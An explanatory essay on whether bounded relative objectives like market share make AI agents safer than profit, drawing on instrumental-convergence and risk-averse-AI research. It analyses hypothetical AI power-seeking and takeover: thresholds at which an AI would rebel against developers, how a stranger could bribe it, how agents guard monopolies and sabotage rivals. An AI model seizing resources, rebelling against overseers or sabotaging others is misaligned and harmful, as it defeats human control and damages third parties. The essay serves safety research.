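# Whether bounded relative objectives such as market share are safer than unbounded absolute ones such as profit

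## What makes an objective bounded or relative, and why might it matter?

An AI agent is a program that makes plans and carries them out on its own. Its objective is the quantity it has been told, trained or otherwise disposed to increase. Agents can now run all or much of a business, including setting prices, ordering stock and bargaining with suppliers. Business people have long judged success by profit (revenue minus costs) and market share (one seller's share of total sales in a market), and an owner can give an agent either measure as its objective. The choice interests AI safety researchers because money, computing power, customers and influence help with nearly any objective, so a capable agent may gather far more of them than its owner intended, which is called resource-seeking. Market share cannot exceed 100 per cent, while profit has no upper bound, which suggests that a market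 share objective would limit resource-seeking.

The owner of a bicycle shop could tell the agent running it to "earn as much as you can" or to "win as large a share of this market as you can". The share instruction sounds more modest, partly because share has a maximum. An agent that held the whole market should have nothing left to pursue, whereas an agent told to earn can always look for another dollar. The share instruction also sounds more modest because the word "this" limits the agent to bicycles in one town. The owner could limit profit in the same way, by asking for as much as possible from bicycles in this town, so a fair comparison applies the same limit to both objectives.

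Another problem is that a firm's market share rises when its rivals sell less, because share is a fraction of total sales. Suppose the shop sells $40,000 of bicycles a month and its rivals together sell $60,000, which gives the shop 40 per cent. A fire in a rival's warehouse then cuts the rivals' combined sales to $40,000. If the disappointed customers don't buy a bicycle elsewhere, the shop's share rises to 50 per cent, though it has not sold or earned any more than before.

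### Four kinds of objective

Market share and profit differ in two respects. An absolute objective depends only on the agent's own results, while a relative objective compares those results with other people's. An objective is bounded if its score has a maximum, whether or not anyone can reach it. All four combinations exist. The table shows the bicycle shop's score under each, supposing that the shop earns $12,000 a month before and after the fire and that the fire cuts its largest rival's profit from $9,000 to $4,000.

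| Objective | Kind | Highest possible score | Before the fire | After the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | absolute, unbounded | none | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Profit, counted only up to $10,000 | absolute, bounded | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit lead (own profit minus the rival's) | relative, unbounded | none | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Market share (likewise rank, or the probability of winning) | relative, bounded | 100 per cent | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |

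The fire changes only the relative scores, and it affects the profit lead over rivals, which has no ceiling, as readily as market share. Market share is both bounded and relative, while profit is neither, so comparing them directly cannot show which property caused a difference in behaviour. Comparing capped profit with plain profit isolates the effect of the ceiling, and comparing the profit lead with plain profit isolates the effect of measuring against rivals.

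The objectives in the bottom row differ in what an agent must do to achieve them fully. An agent ranked by profit needs a lead of only one dollar to come first. An agent scored on market share gets a perfect score only when its rivals sell nothing, and an agent scored on its probability of winning gets a perfect score only when it is certain to win.

### Bounded and satiable

Market share is s = x/(x+R), where x is the agent's sales or resources and R is the combined amount of its rivals. However large x grows, s stays below 1 as long as R is above zero, so share is bounded. But if R is fixed, increasing x always raises s, though by less and less, so a modest amount of x may not be enough. If a shop's rivals keep selling $60,000 a month while the market grows, the shop needs monthly sales of $540,000 for a 90 per cent share, $5.94 million for 99 per cent and $59.94 million for 99.9 per cent.

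An objective is satiable if a modest amount of resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses oxygen as an everyday example: a diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles oxygen canisters at home. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe "resource-satiable" values, which a rich enough society could satisfy with a tiny fraction of its resources.

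Two objectives with the same upper bound can differ greatly in how easily they are satisfied. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, recommends the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the value of extra money falls. The function can never exceed 1. With α at 0.01, a hundred dollars yields 63 per cent of the maximum and five hundred yields more than 99 per cent. With α at 0.000001, the maximum is still 1, but getting as close to it takes five million dollars. For market share, how much it takes to get close to the maximum depends on R, the size of other people's businesses, which the agent may be able to change.

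Measuring oneself against others doesn't make a want easier to satisfy either. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He expected growth to satisfy the absolute needs within about a century, but thought the relative ones "may indeed be insatiable" because they rise with the general level. This is nearly the opposite of the intuition about the bicycle shop. The desire for superiority Keynes described looks more like wanting a profit lead than wanting market share, so his remark doesn't settle the question for share. It does show that comparison alone doesn't provide a stopping point, so any stopping point has to come from the ceiling.

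Real agents probably have several goals at once, a point the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* emphasizes. If even one of an AI's preferences is insatiable, its preferences as a whole are insatiable. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could spend more resources on making sure the car was red and on defending it against anyone who might repaint it. The argument about combined preferences is correct, but a remaining preference that is nearly satisfied gives an AI only a weak reason to acquire more resources, and a small drawback can outweigh it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, because refusing needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

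### Why an agent would gather resources at all

The usual answer is instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the thesis that some intermediate goals help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent running a shop can use money to advertise if it wants market share, or to get cheaper stock if it wants profit. Staying switched on helps with both.

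Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, concedes in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that people, himself included, have often left the idea too vague. He lists the conditions that must hold before an AI would seize power. The AI must make plans, act on them, and consider seizing power as one of them. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it. And seizing power must look better to it, all things considered, than carrying on as normal.

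He illustrates the last condition with an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million, with even odds of success and a life on the run if it works. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Capping an agent's score affects the first two factors, and scoring it against rivals changes what counts as a gain. Neither gives the agent any aversion to stealing.

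In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis do not establish it in the strong form that arguments for catastrophe require. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, and an agent that pursues some power might stop short of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

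Thorstad then addresses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which shows that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among the states an agent can reach, the best moves tend to be those that keep more options open. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state for ever, so the theorem seems to imply that agents will resist it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would enter Dreamland and never leave. If that seems implausible, then counting shuffled rewards is a poor guide to what a trained agent will do.

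This part of his case is strong, but he is less convincing when he infers a model's good sense from conversation. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused. A refusal in a chat is weak evidence of how a model would behave over a long task with money at stake.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes an intermediate position. He defines power as the ability to bring about a larger set of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, and proves that on several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals will tend to prefer more power. He also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of situations by how much power they offer. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most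 outcomes nearly worthless wants better odds of the few good ones, and these are different kinds of power. The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger for those with a real chance at near-absolute power.

The model in Tarsney's paper has finitely many outcomes, so every agent in it has a bounded utility function, yet power is still a convergent goal. A maximum score is therefore not enough to remove the tendency to seek power. Tarsney leaves open how far seeking power for oneself means taking it from others. A group of friends can all have full power over their pizza toppings if each will defer to whoever speaks up, but not if they want different things and won't defer. A relative objective such as market share makes some of that conflict unavoidable, because one firm can gain share only if others lose it.

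Much of this dispute concerns the fate of humanity, but the choice between market share and profit can also matter when the stakes are lower, because it can affect how much an agent tries to acquire and from whom. Thorstad's bank example is a useful warning even then, because an agent's other values may matter more than whether its objective is bounded or relative.

### Instructions, rewards and learned goals

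The word "objective" can refer to three things, which can differ within a single agent. An instruction is what the owner writes. A training reward is the score developers used during training to strengthen some of the agent's behaviour over the rest. A learned goal is what the finished agent pursues. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), distinguishes what training rewards an agent for optimising from what the agent learns to optimise internally. Researchers have seen the two diverge in small systems. For example, an agent they trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. A developer who rewards market share may therefore not get an agent that pursues it.

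The difference also matters for attempts to make agents satiable. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) lists first-person traits for a model to acquire, including "I am content with enough". Another trait limits this caution to the agent's own resources, so the agent will maximise expected value with a user's money if the user wants that. If such an agent were given the profit instruction in the bicycle shop, it could be content with limited resources of its own and still maximise the owner's profit without limit.

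### What "safer" means

In this comparison, one objective is safer than another if it leads the agent to take less from other people. Taking is narrower than acquiring. For example, a shop that doubles its sales because it has better bicycles has acquired a lot but taken little, since its customers and suppliers chose to trade with it.

A safer objective also leads to less harm to rivals and to third parties such as workers and customers. An agent can cause such harm without acquiring anything, for example by swamping a competitor with fake orders.

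The remaining part of safety is that the agent has less reason to gamble on seizing everything. A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its average payoff, and a risk-averse one values it at less. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people are risk-averse about power. They would much rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives, though the average is the same. *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates how much less humans might have to offer an AI with this attitude. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. If it is risk-neutral about resources, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it cooperative. Suppose instead that it has the utility function above, with α at 0.01, and thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay what they promise. Rebellion is then worth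 about 0.5 to it, and a promise of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. No promise is large enough if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid.

That result depends on how much of the agent's maximum utility comes from the first few hundred dollars. If an agent values every percentage point of market share equally, the first few points add no more utility than later ones. An agent that maximises its expected share and holds 40 per cent of the bicycle trade would accept a coin-flip between the whole market and nothing, because the coin-flip gives it an expected share of 50 per cent.

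## Does a ceiling on the score put a ceiling on acquisition?

Suppose a town spends $100,000 a month on bicycles whatever its shops do, and one shop has 40 per cent of the trade. An agent that maximises the shop's expected market share would stake that 40 per cent on a coin-flip for the whole trade, because the gamble gives it 50 per cent on average. Each percentage point of share is worth exactly $1,000 of sales, so an agent that maximises expected sales would always make the same choice. Here it would stake $40,000 a month for an even chance of $100,000, which is $50,000 on average.

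### When the total cannot change

This holds for every choice the agents could face, as long as the total, T, stays fixed. An agent with sales of x has a share of s = x/T, and dividing two amounts by the same constant doesn't change which is larger. The average share from a gamble is the average amount divided by T, so the two objectives rank gambles alike as well. Share can't exceed 100 per cent by definition, and it reaches that limit when x = T. The sales-maximising agent can't go beyond T either, because the town has no more money to spend on bicycles. Neither agent has any reason to stop before reaching that ceiling.

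The equivalence is between share of sales and amount of sales. Profit also subtracts costs. For that reason, and not because share has a ceiling, an agent maximising profit would refuse a sale that loses money, while an agent maximising share might accept it.

Maximising share differs from maximising sales only when somebody's actions change the market's total sales. Suppose the shop could sponsor a cycling festival that would raise its own monthly sales from $40,000 to $50,000 and its rivals' combined sales from $60,000 to $90,000. An agent maximising sales would sponsor the festival, but one maximising share would not, because its share would fall from 40 per cent to about 36 per cent. An agent's share rises exactly when its sales grow by a larger percentage than its rivals' sales. Here the shop's sales would grow by 25 per cent and its rivals' by 50 per cent.

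The rule partly supports the intuition that share is the more modest objective. Forty per cent of a $100,000 market and 40 per cent of a $10 million market give the same score, so a share agent has no reason to enlarge the market for its own sake. But it has a reason to outgrow its rivals at any market size, and its score also rises if it stays the same size while they shrink.

### Keeping up with growing rivals

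An agent that only wants to keep the share it has can still need more and more. Suppose it has 20 units of sales and its rivals have 80, which gives it 20 per cent. If the rivals grow to 160, its 20 units are only 11 per cent of the market, and it needs 40 units to get back to 20 per cent. Solving s = x/(x+R) for x gives the amount it needs for any share:

x = R × s/(1 − s)

The amount rises in proportion to R, the rivals' combined sales, and since R has no upper limit, x has none.

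Two agents of this kind can push each other to acquire more and more. Suppose two firms make up a market and each owner tells its agent to hold at least 60 per cent. Each agent then needs one and a half times as much as the other. If one has 100 units, the other needs 150, so the first needs 225, and after ten steps the larger firm has almost 5,800 units, even though neither score has passed 100 per cent. If the owners had asked for 40 per cent each, any equal split would have satisfied both agents and they could have stopped at 100 units. Both agents can be satisfied only if their targets add up to no more than the whole market. By contrast, an agent with a capped absolute objective, such as profit counted only up to $10,000, doesn't need more when its rivals get richer.

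In practice, costs would end such a race. Suppose two identical agents each value the whole market at $100,000, count every dollar spent on competing as a dollar lost, and win a share equal to their fraction of the combined spending. Each will spend until its last dollar buys a dollar's worth of market. If one agent spends x and the other spends R, the first reaches that point when 100,000 × R/(x+R)² = 1. Because the agents are identical, both stop at $25,000, having together spent half the value of the market. They stop because they count spending as a loss, whereas an agent with a pure share objective would value money only as a means to more share.

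### Guarding a monopoly

An agent with the whole market has the highest possible score, but it could lose some of that market later. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new shop will open next month and take half the market. The agent's expected share next month is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50, or 95 per cent. Halving the chance of entry would raise that to 97.5 per cent, and cutting it to 1 per cent would raise it to 99.5 per cent. So even with a perfect score, the agent has reason to acquire more resources, for example by leasing every suitable shopfront in town, signing the wholesalers to exclusive contracts and building up a reserve for a price war.

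A monopolist that maximises profit would also pay to keep the newcomer out, but no more than the loss it expects from the threat. Suppose it earns $30,000 a month as a monopoly and would earn $10,000 if it had to split the market. A 10 per cent chance of losing $20,000 costs it $2,000 on average, so it would pay at most $2,000 to remove the threat for that month. The share agent would pay the full $30,000 to remove the same threat, which lowers its expected share by five points, provided it could still keep the shop open. In this case the unbounded objective limits spending more than the bounded one, because money spent on keeping the newcomer out reduces profit but not market share.

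### Making certain

Uncertainty has the same effect on agents with much smaller targets. *Superintelligence 12*, notes from 2014 for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his argument that even a goal that looks self-limiting can lead to unlimited acquisition. An agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips might miscount them, or its sensors might be faulty. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that it has made ten, it can score a little higher by checking again than by stopping, and then a little higher still by building a better sensor. Bostrom calls the outcome "infrastructure profusion", meaning that the agent turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, at humanity's expense. The AI that keeps guarding its red car is another example.

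The equivalent for a shop is a safety margin. Suppose the owner asks for a 40 per cent market share every month, and monthly share is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of five percentage points. To be 95 per cent sure of reaching 40 per cent in a given month, the agent must average about 48 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure, it must average about 52 per cent, and to be 99.9 per cent sure, about 55 per cent, which is over a third more than the owner asked for. The share the agent needs therefore rises with the certainty it aims for, even though the target stays fixed.

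How long the agent keeps checking depends on whether checking uses up anything it cares about. Suppose one check raises its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent and the next raises it to 99.999 per cent. The first adds 0.0009 to its expected score and the second adds 0.00009. If the agent counted each check as a loss of even 0.0001, it would make the first and skip the second. An agent that cares only about paperclips doesn't count the electricity it uses as a loss, so Bostrom's version never stops. One that also cared slightly about thrift, or about leaving other people's property alone, would stop early. The argument is therefore sound for an agent with a single goal but much weaker for one with ordinary scruples.

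Several readers in the discussion below *Superintelligence 12* replied that a well-designed agent wouldn't maximise anything. One pointed to the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", meaning they accept a good enough answer and move on to the next problem. Another proposed letting the agent stop at a stated level of certainty, and limiting the computation, energy and space it could use. A sceptic answered that there may still be one best option once an agent has combined all its preferences, and that it then makes sense to take it.

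Satisficing removes the reason for endless checking. If 95 per cent certainty is enough, an agent that has reached it gains nothing from another sensor. But satisficing only determines which plans are acceptable, and buying up the entire wire industry is also an acceptable way to be 95 per cent sure of ten paperclips. The agent needs a further rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as taking the one that uses the fewest resources, and that rule would provide most of the restraint on acquisition.

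### Steeply diminishing value

The reading-group notes list other features that should make an agent less interested in building infrastructure, including short time horizons, goals that take few resources to fulfil, and risk-averse preferences. *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, works out the last of these in most detail. The AI in their example has the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), and it would give up a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe for a promise of about $394, even if it thought the promise only 51 per cent likely to be kept.

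Now take an AI that faces the same odds and has the same maximum score of 1, but values its share of all resources linearly, so that each percentage point counts as much as the last. A promised share s is worth 0.51s to it and rebellion is worth 0.5, so humans would have to promise it more than 0.5/0.51, or just over 98 per cent of everything, which is 50 times as much as they would keep. The previous AI accepts less than the price of a bicycle, even though its odds and the ceiling on its score are the same.

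The two AIs differ in how quickly they approach their ceilings. If p is the chance that rebellion succeeds and q is the AI's trust in the promise, the risk-averse AI accepts any payment above 100 × ln(q/(q − p)) dollars, while the linear AI requires a share above p/q. The table gives both thresholds for several odds, with payments rounded up to the next dollar.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Trust in the promise | Payment the risk-averse AI accepts | Share of everything the linear AI accepts |
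|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 99 per cent | $11 | 10.1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 90 per cent | $82 | 55.6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 51 per cent | $394 | 98.0 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 95 per cent | $295 | 94.7 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 90 per cent | no payment is enough | no share is enough |

The ceiling does help, though. An AI with the utility function ln(1 + w) values extra wealth less as it grows richer, but its utility has no maximum. Suppose successful rebellion would bring it $1 quadrillion, with a 50 per cent chance of success. With 90 per cent trust, it would accept about $215 million not to rebel. With 51 per cent trust, it would hold out for about $508 trillion. Both prices rise without limit as the prize grows, whereas the risk-averse AI's price stays the same. Thornley and MacAskill prefer a bounded function partly because, without a bound, some prize would always be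 large enough to make the AI rebel. So an agent needs a ceiling to be safe against enormous prizes, but the ceiling is useful only if the agent can come close to it with few resources, and market share doesn't meet that second condition.

The exact steepness doesn't matter much. If the number in the exponent is 10,000 times smaller, the AI is almost risk-neutral in gambles with a thousand dollars at stake, but it still accepts about $3.94 million to give up the universe. Thornley and MacAskill convert these sums into wages by assuming that the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, which turns $394 into about ten cents a day and $3.94 million into about $1,000 a day. They argue that even the higher wage would be far less than a day of superintelligent work is worth.

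A function can also be too steep. If the example AI can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it, it cooperates. If the number in the exponent were above roughly 0.07 rather than 0.01, it would steal, because $10 would already satisfy it so well that the better odds would outweigh the larger sum. An extremely risk-averse shop agent might therefore steal small amounts from the till even if it never tried to take over the town's bicycle trade.

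Diminishing value also doesn't stop an agent from acquiring things when it can do so safely. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that their AI would still prefer more resources to fewer, and that an AI without this preference would be better if anyone knew how to train one. They also deny that a rich AI would necessarily work less hard. The curve describes choices between gambles, and an AI could work as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth. The curve changes how much risk the AI will accept for a further gain. With a secure $800, such an AI has 99.97 per cent of its maximum utility, so it would refuse even a bid for the whole universe if the chance of losing everything were greater than about 1 in 3,000. An agent that values its share linearly and has a secure 40 per cent would make the same bid with a 41 per cent chance of success.

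### Objections to risk-averse AIs

The last row of the table shows the most serious limit, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs could be in that position. They answer that less powerful AIs will come first, if only because a powerful AI is weaker earlier in its training. These weaker AIs would have to worry that an apparent opportunity was a test or that somebody was watching. Developers could pay them to help align their successors. This is a reasonable way to gain time, but it depends on the successors being aligned, since the payments won't restrain them.

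In another version of Bostrom's argument about certainty, an AI that already has nearly everything it wants might seize control to protect it, since humans are unpredictable and could take it away. Thornley and MacAskill test this with an AI that wants blue paperclips and is averse to red ones. They suppose a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which 2,000 red paperclips are created, which successful rebellion would prevent. If the AI rebels, it fails half the time, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of the full catastrophe. If it cooperates, there is a 9.8 per cent chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2 per cent chance of one that it can soften by spending its $394 payment on blue paperclips. The AI considers the softened catastrophe only about a fiftieth as bad, so it cooperates. The margin is thin at $394 and widens as the payment increases. As before, the result holds only if payment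 is more likely than successful rebellion.

The red paperclips show that the utility function has a ceiling but no floor. Its value at 2,000 red paperclips is about minus 485 million, against a maximum of 1. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Thornley and MacAskill concede that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might disobey useful instructions that carried a tiny risk of disaster. It might even drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They advise companies not to combine this function with the goal of maximising welfare. Market share does better here because it can't fall below zero, so a share agent has no comparable loss to avoid.

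Other critics suspect that risk aversion would only postpone takeover, because a cautious AI might collect its wages until it, or some other AI, was strong enough to win. On this view, developers might prefer risk-neutral or even risk-seeking AIs for now, because these would rebel while the odds were against them, fail, and leave unmistakable evidence that something was wrong. The critics are probably right that a failed rebellion would convince more people than any laboratory result. But rebellions with poor odds sometimes succeed. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Thornley and MacAskill propose getting evidence less dangerously by giving a risk-averse AI a modest sum, letting it buy what it likes after some vetting, and looking at what it buys.

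An AI that works for ten cents a day can be hard to bribe, even though it wants so little, because it cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If it trusts its developer's promise of $394 at 51 per cent and a stranger's promise at 50 per cent, the stranger can't win it over with any offer, however large. Developers can earn trust by building up a record of paying, while any message from a stranger might be a test. But if the AI trusted the developer at only 40 per cent and the stranger at 60 per cent, the stranger could outbid the developer's $394 with about $107. An agent that is satisfied with little is less inclined to seize things for itself, but whoever it trusts most can still buy its help.

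### Paying for what an agent already wants

Redwood Research takes the unintended goals an AI already has as given and argues for satisfying those that are easy to satisfy. It compares these goals to hunger. A person motivated by hunger can still be good as long as they can eat, even though the motive isn't noble. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to get food, so stable societies give them other ways.

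Under the proposal, developers would set the reward by offering an AI a choice between a guaranteed amount and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide. They would adjust the guaranteed amount until the AI was roughly indifferent. They would then give it that reward on every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. If all the AI's unintended preferences were this easy to satisfy, it would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep giving the reward. At 90 per cent confidence, the threshold would be about 89 per cent.

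Whether a preference is suitable depends on how much people must give up to satisfy it, and a maximum score doesn't determine that. Redwood Research considers the desire for a high score from a grader a likely candidate, because a developer can grant it while giving up almost nothing. A desire for influence over the AI systems that do a company's most important work would take much more to satisfy, as would a desire for things to happen far away or in the distant future. The two kinds of preference can sound very similar. If an agent wants the monthly report to show a 100 per cent market share, its developer could simply enter the number. Satisfying an agent that wants 100 per cent of the actual customers would take far more, and its rivals would bear most of the loss.

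The proposal has weaknesses of its own. If an AI mostly wants cheap rewards but is also partly ambitious, providing those rewards leaves ambition as its main unmet motive, although it could still lose the rewards if caught. A satisfied AI might also get lazy, though Redwood Research thinks developers could test for this and perhaps train it away. Developers also first have to learn what the AI wants. In a small trial, the proposal's author offered the model Claude Opus 4.6 either a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for good work, or a 90 per cent chance of the cheap thing it most wanted. In both runs, the model largely denied having preferences of this sort. Two runs reveal little about the model's preferences, but they show that asking may not be enough.

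### The size of the market

The definition of the market limits an agent that maximizes market share more than the 100 per cent ceiling does. Suppose a town spends $200,000 a year on snacks, and an owner tells an agent to win as large a share of that spending as possible. The agent can gain at most $200,000 in annual sales by following the instruction literally. Selling shoes, or selling snacks in the next town, would add nothing to its score.

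As with the bicycle shop, the owner could put the same limit on a profit instruction. An agent can't earn more from the town's snack buyers than they spend, so the most either agent can take from them is the same $200,000 a year.

Scope limits what counts towards the score, but not what might help to raise it. Profits from the next town could pay for price cuts in this one, and owning the regional warehouse would make the snack monopoly safer. An agent capable enough to run those businesses at little cost might do so even if it cared only about one town's snacks. For most agents, the trouble and expense would soon outweigh gaining another fraction of a percentage point of market share. The scope also needs a fixed definition. A company that sells $4,000 of snacks from vending machines might have 2 per cent of the town's snack market but 80 per cent of its $5,000 vending-machine market. An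 agent that could choose the definition could raise its score by picking the narrower market, which would be harmless but would disappoint the owner.

An agent told to maximise its share of the world's wealth could still score no higher than 100 per cent, but its objective would not be limited to a particular market, so anything it could acquire would count. To hold 99 per cent, it would need 99 times as much as everyone else combined, and it would reach 100 per cent only when nobody else owned anything. If the world's wealth were fixed, it would make the same choices as an agent told to become as rich as possible.

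## When does a share objective reward shrinking rivals?

People can create or destroy wealth, so an agent can raise its share of the world's wealth by destroying other people's resources, without gaining any itself. It may even sacrifice some of its own resources to do this, and how much it will sacrifice depends on how large its share already is.

### What a rival's loss is worth

Differentiating the market share formula, s = x/(x+R), shows how small changes affect the agent's share. One more unit for the agent raises its share by R/(x+R)², while one unit fewer for its rivals raises it by x/(x+R)². A unit that the rivals lose is therefore worth x/R, or s/(1 − s), times as much to the agent as a unit it gains. The agent will sacrifice up to s/(1 − s) of its own units to destroy one of its rivals' units.

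| Agent's share of a 100-unit market | Gain from one more unit of its own | Gain from one unit fewer for rivals | Most it will give up to destroy one rival unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.80 points | 0.20 points | 0.25 units |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 points | 0.50 points | 1 unit |
| 80 per cent | 0.20 points | 0.80 points | 4 units |
| 95 per cent | 0.05 points | 0.95 points | 19 units |

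An agent with 20 per cent of the market gains four times as much share from making a new sale as from destroying a rival's, so it will mostly try to grow unless destroying sales is much cheaper. Once it has more than half the market, it gains more share from destroying a rival's sale than from making a new one.

Suppose an agent has 80 units, its rivals have 20, and it can burn 10 of its own units to destroy 5 of theirs. It would be left with 70 units out of 85, and its share would rise from 80 to 82.4 per cent. An agent that maximises share would do this, even though both sides end up with fewer units. If the agent had 20 units and its rivals had 80, the same act would leave it with 10 units out of 85, and its share would fall to 11.8 per cent. As with the cycling festival, the agent's share rises only if it loses a smaller percentage of its units than its rivals lose of theirs. The dominant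 agent loses 12.5 per cent while its rivals lose 25 per cent, whereas the small agent loses 50 per cent while its rivals lose 6.25 per cent.

An agent that maximises its profit lead, which is an unbounded relative objective, will sacrifice up to one dollar of its own profit to destroy one dollar of its rival's, whoever is ahead. It would not sacrifice $10 to destroy $5, because its lead would shrink by $5. An agent that maximises its own profit would sacrifice profit to damage a rival only if the damage brought it profit later. An agent that maximises market share is therefore more destructive than the profit-lead agent when it dominates the market, and less destructive when its share is small.

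This pattern comes from dividing by the rivals' amount, not from the ceiling on share. An agent scored on the ratio x/R, which has no upper limit, would make the same sacrifices, because x/R rises whenever share does.

These calculations assume that no one else picks up the sales rivals lose. If every customer of a damaged rival bought from the agent instead, total sales would stay the same, and an agent maximising its own sales would have just as much reason to cause the damage as one maximising its market share.

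### Deterring a dominant agent

The ceiling does matter once an attack might backfire. Suppose every attack carries the same chance that a regulator will catch the agent and close its business. An agent with 95 per cent of the market can gain at most 5 points of share and could lose all 95. Even an attack that would wipe out every rival is worth making only if the chance of closure is below 1 − s. That limit is 5 per cent for this agent, 20 per cent for one with an 80 per cent share and 80 per cent for one with a 20 per cent share. An agent scored on x/R would accept almost any risk to get rid of its last rival, because its score would then be infinite.

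This advantage is narrower than it looks, because a small agent can seldom destroy all its rivals. Destroying five rival units in a 100-unit market raises a 20 per cent share to 21.1 per cent and an 80 per cent share to 84.2 per cent. Either agent would accept up to a 5 per cent chance of closure for that gain. The dominant agent is easier to deter only because it has fewer rival units to destroy. Fines may not deter it well. If an agent with 95 units destroyed one of its rivals' five units and lost 18 of its own to a fine, its share would still rise slightly.

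There is some evidence that penalties reduce sabotage. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of economic research, describes a study of the judo world championships that treated defensive fouls as sabotage. The number of these fouls rose after a 2009 rule change let each competitor commit one without penalty. In laboratory contests, players also held back from sabotage when their victims could retaliate. But victims can retaliate only if they find out who harmed them and meet that player again.

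Competition law is strictest with the firms that gain most from shrinking their rivals. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a lasting share of 50 per cent or more is normally evidence that a firm is dominant, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40 per cent. A dominant firm has a special responsibility not to distort competition. Fifty per cent also happens to be the share above which a share agent values a rival's lost unit more than an extra unit of its own.

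An agent pursuing market share may still take risks with its rivals' business that it wouldn't take with its own. Suppose it sells 40 units and its rivals sell 60, and it can lobby for a rule that is equally likely to cut their sales to 30 or raise them to 90. Their expected sales would stay at 60, but the agent's expected share would rise from 40 to about 44 per cent. If the rule instead left rivals' sales at 60 and was equally likely to cut the agent's own sales to 20 or raise them to 60, its expected share would fall to 37.5 per cent.

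### Ways to shrink a rival

Economists have studied this kind of behaviour in contests, where people spend resources they can't get back to win a prize. The simplest formula in the field sets each player's chance of winning at their effort divided by everyone's total effort, as *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) explains. This is the market share formula with effort in place of sales. Chowdhury and Gürtler define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. A contestant keeps sabotaging until the cost of a little more, including any likely punishment, equals what it adds to the expected prize.

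A firm can often shrink a rival just by raising the rival's costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) lists several ways to do this, including exclusive contracts with distributors, advertising that rivals must match, and mandatory product standards that cost a large firm almost nothing. Even if the rival stays open, it sells less once its costs rise, so the larger firm can immediately raise its own price or market share.

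They also show that this is profitable when the price at which the larger firm can sell its current output rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a new safety test would cost a large bicycle shop $5 per bicycle and its small rivals $30. If the market price rose by $12, the large shop would earn $7 more on each bicycle, and an agent maximising its profit would lobby for the test. If the price did not rise, the shop would lose $5 on each bicycle and the same agent would oppose the test. An agent maximising market share would favour the test in both cases, as long as the test shrank the rivals' sales by a larger percentage than the shop's.

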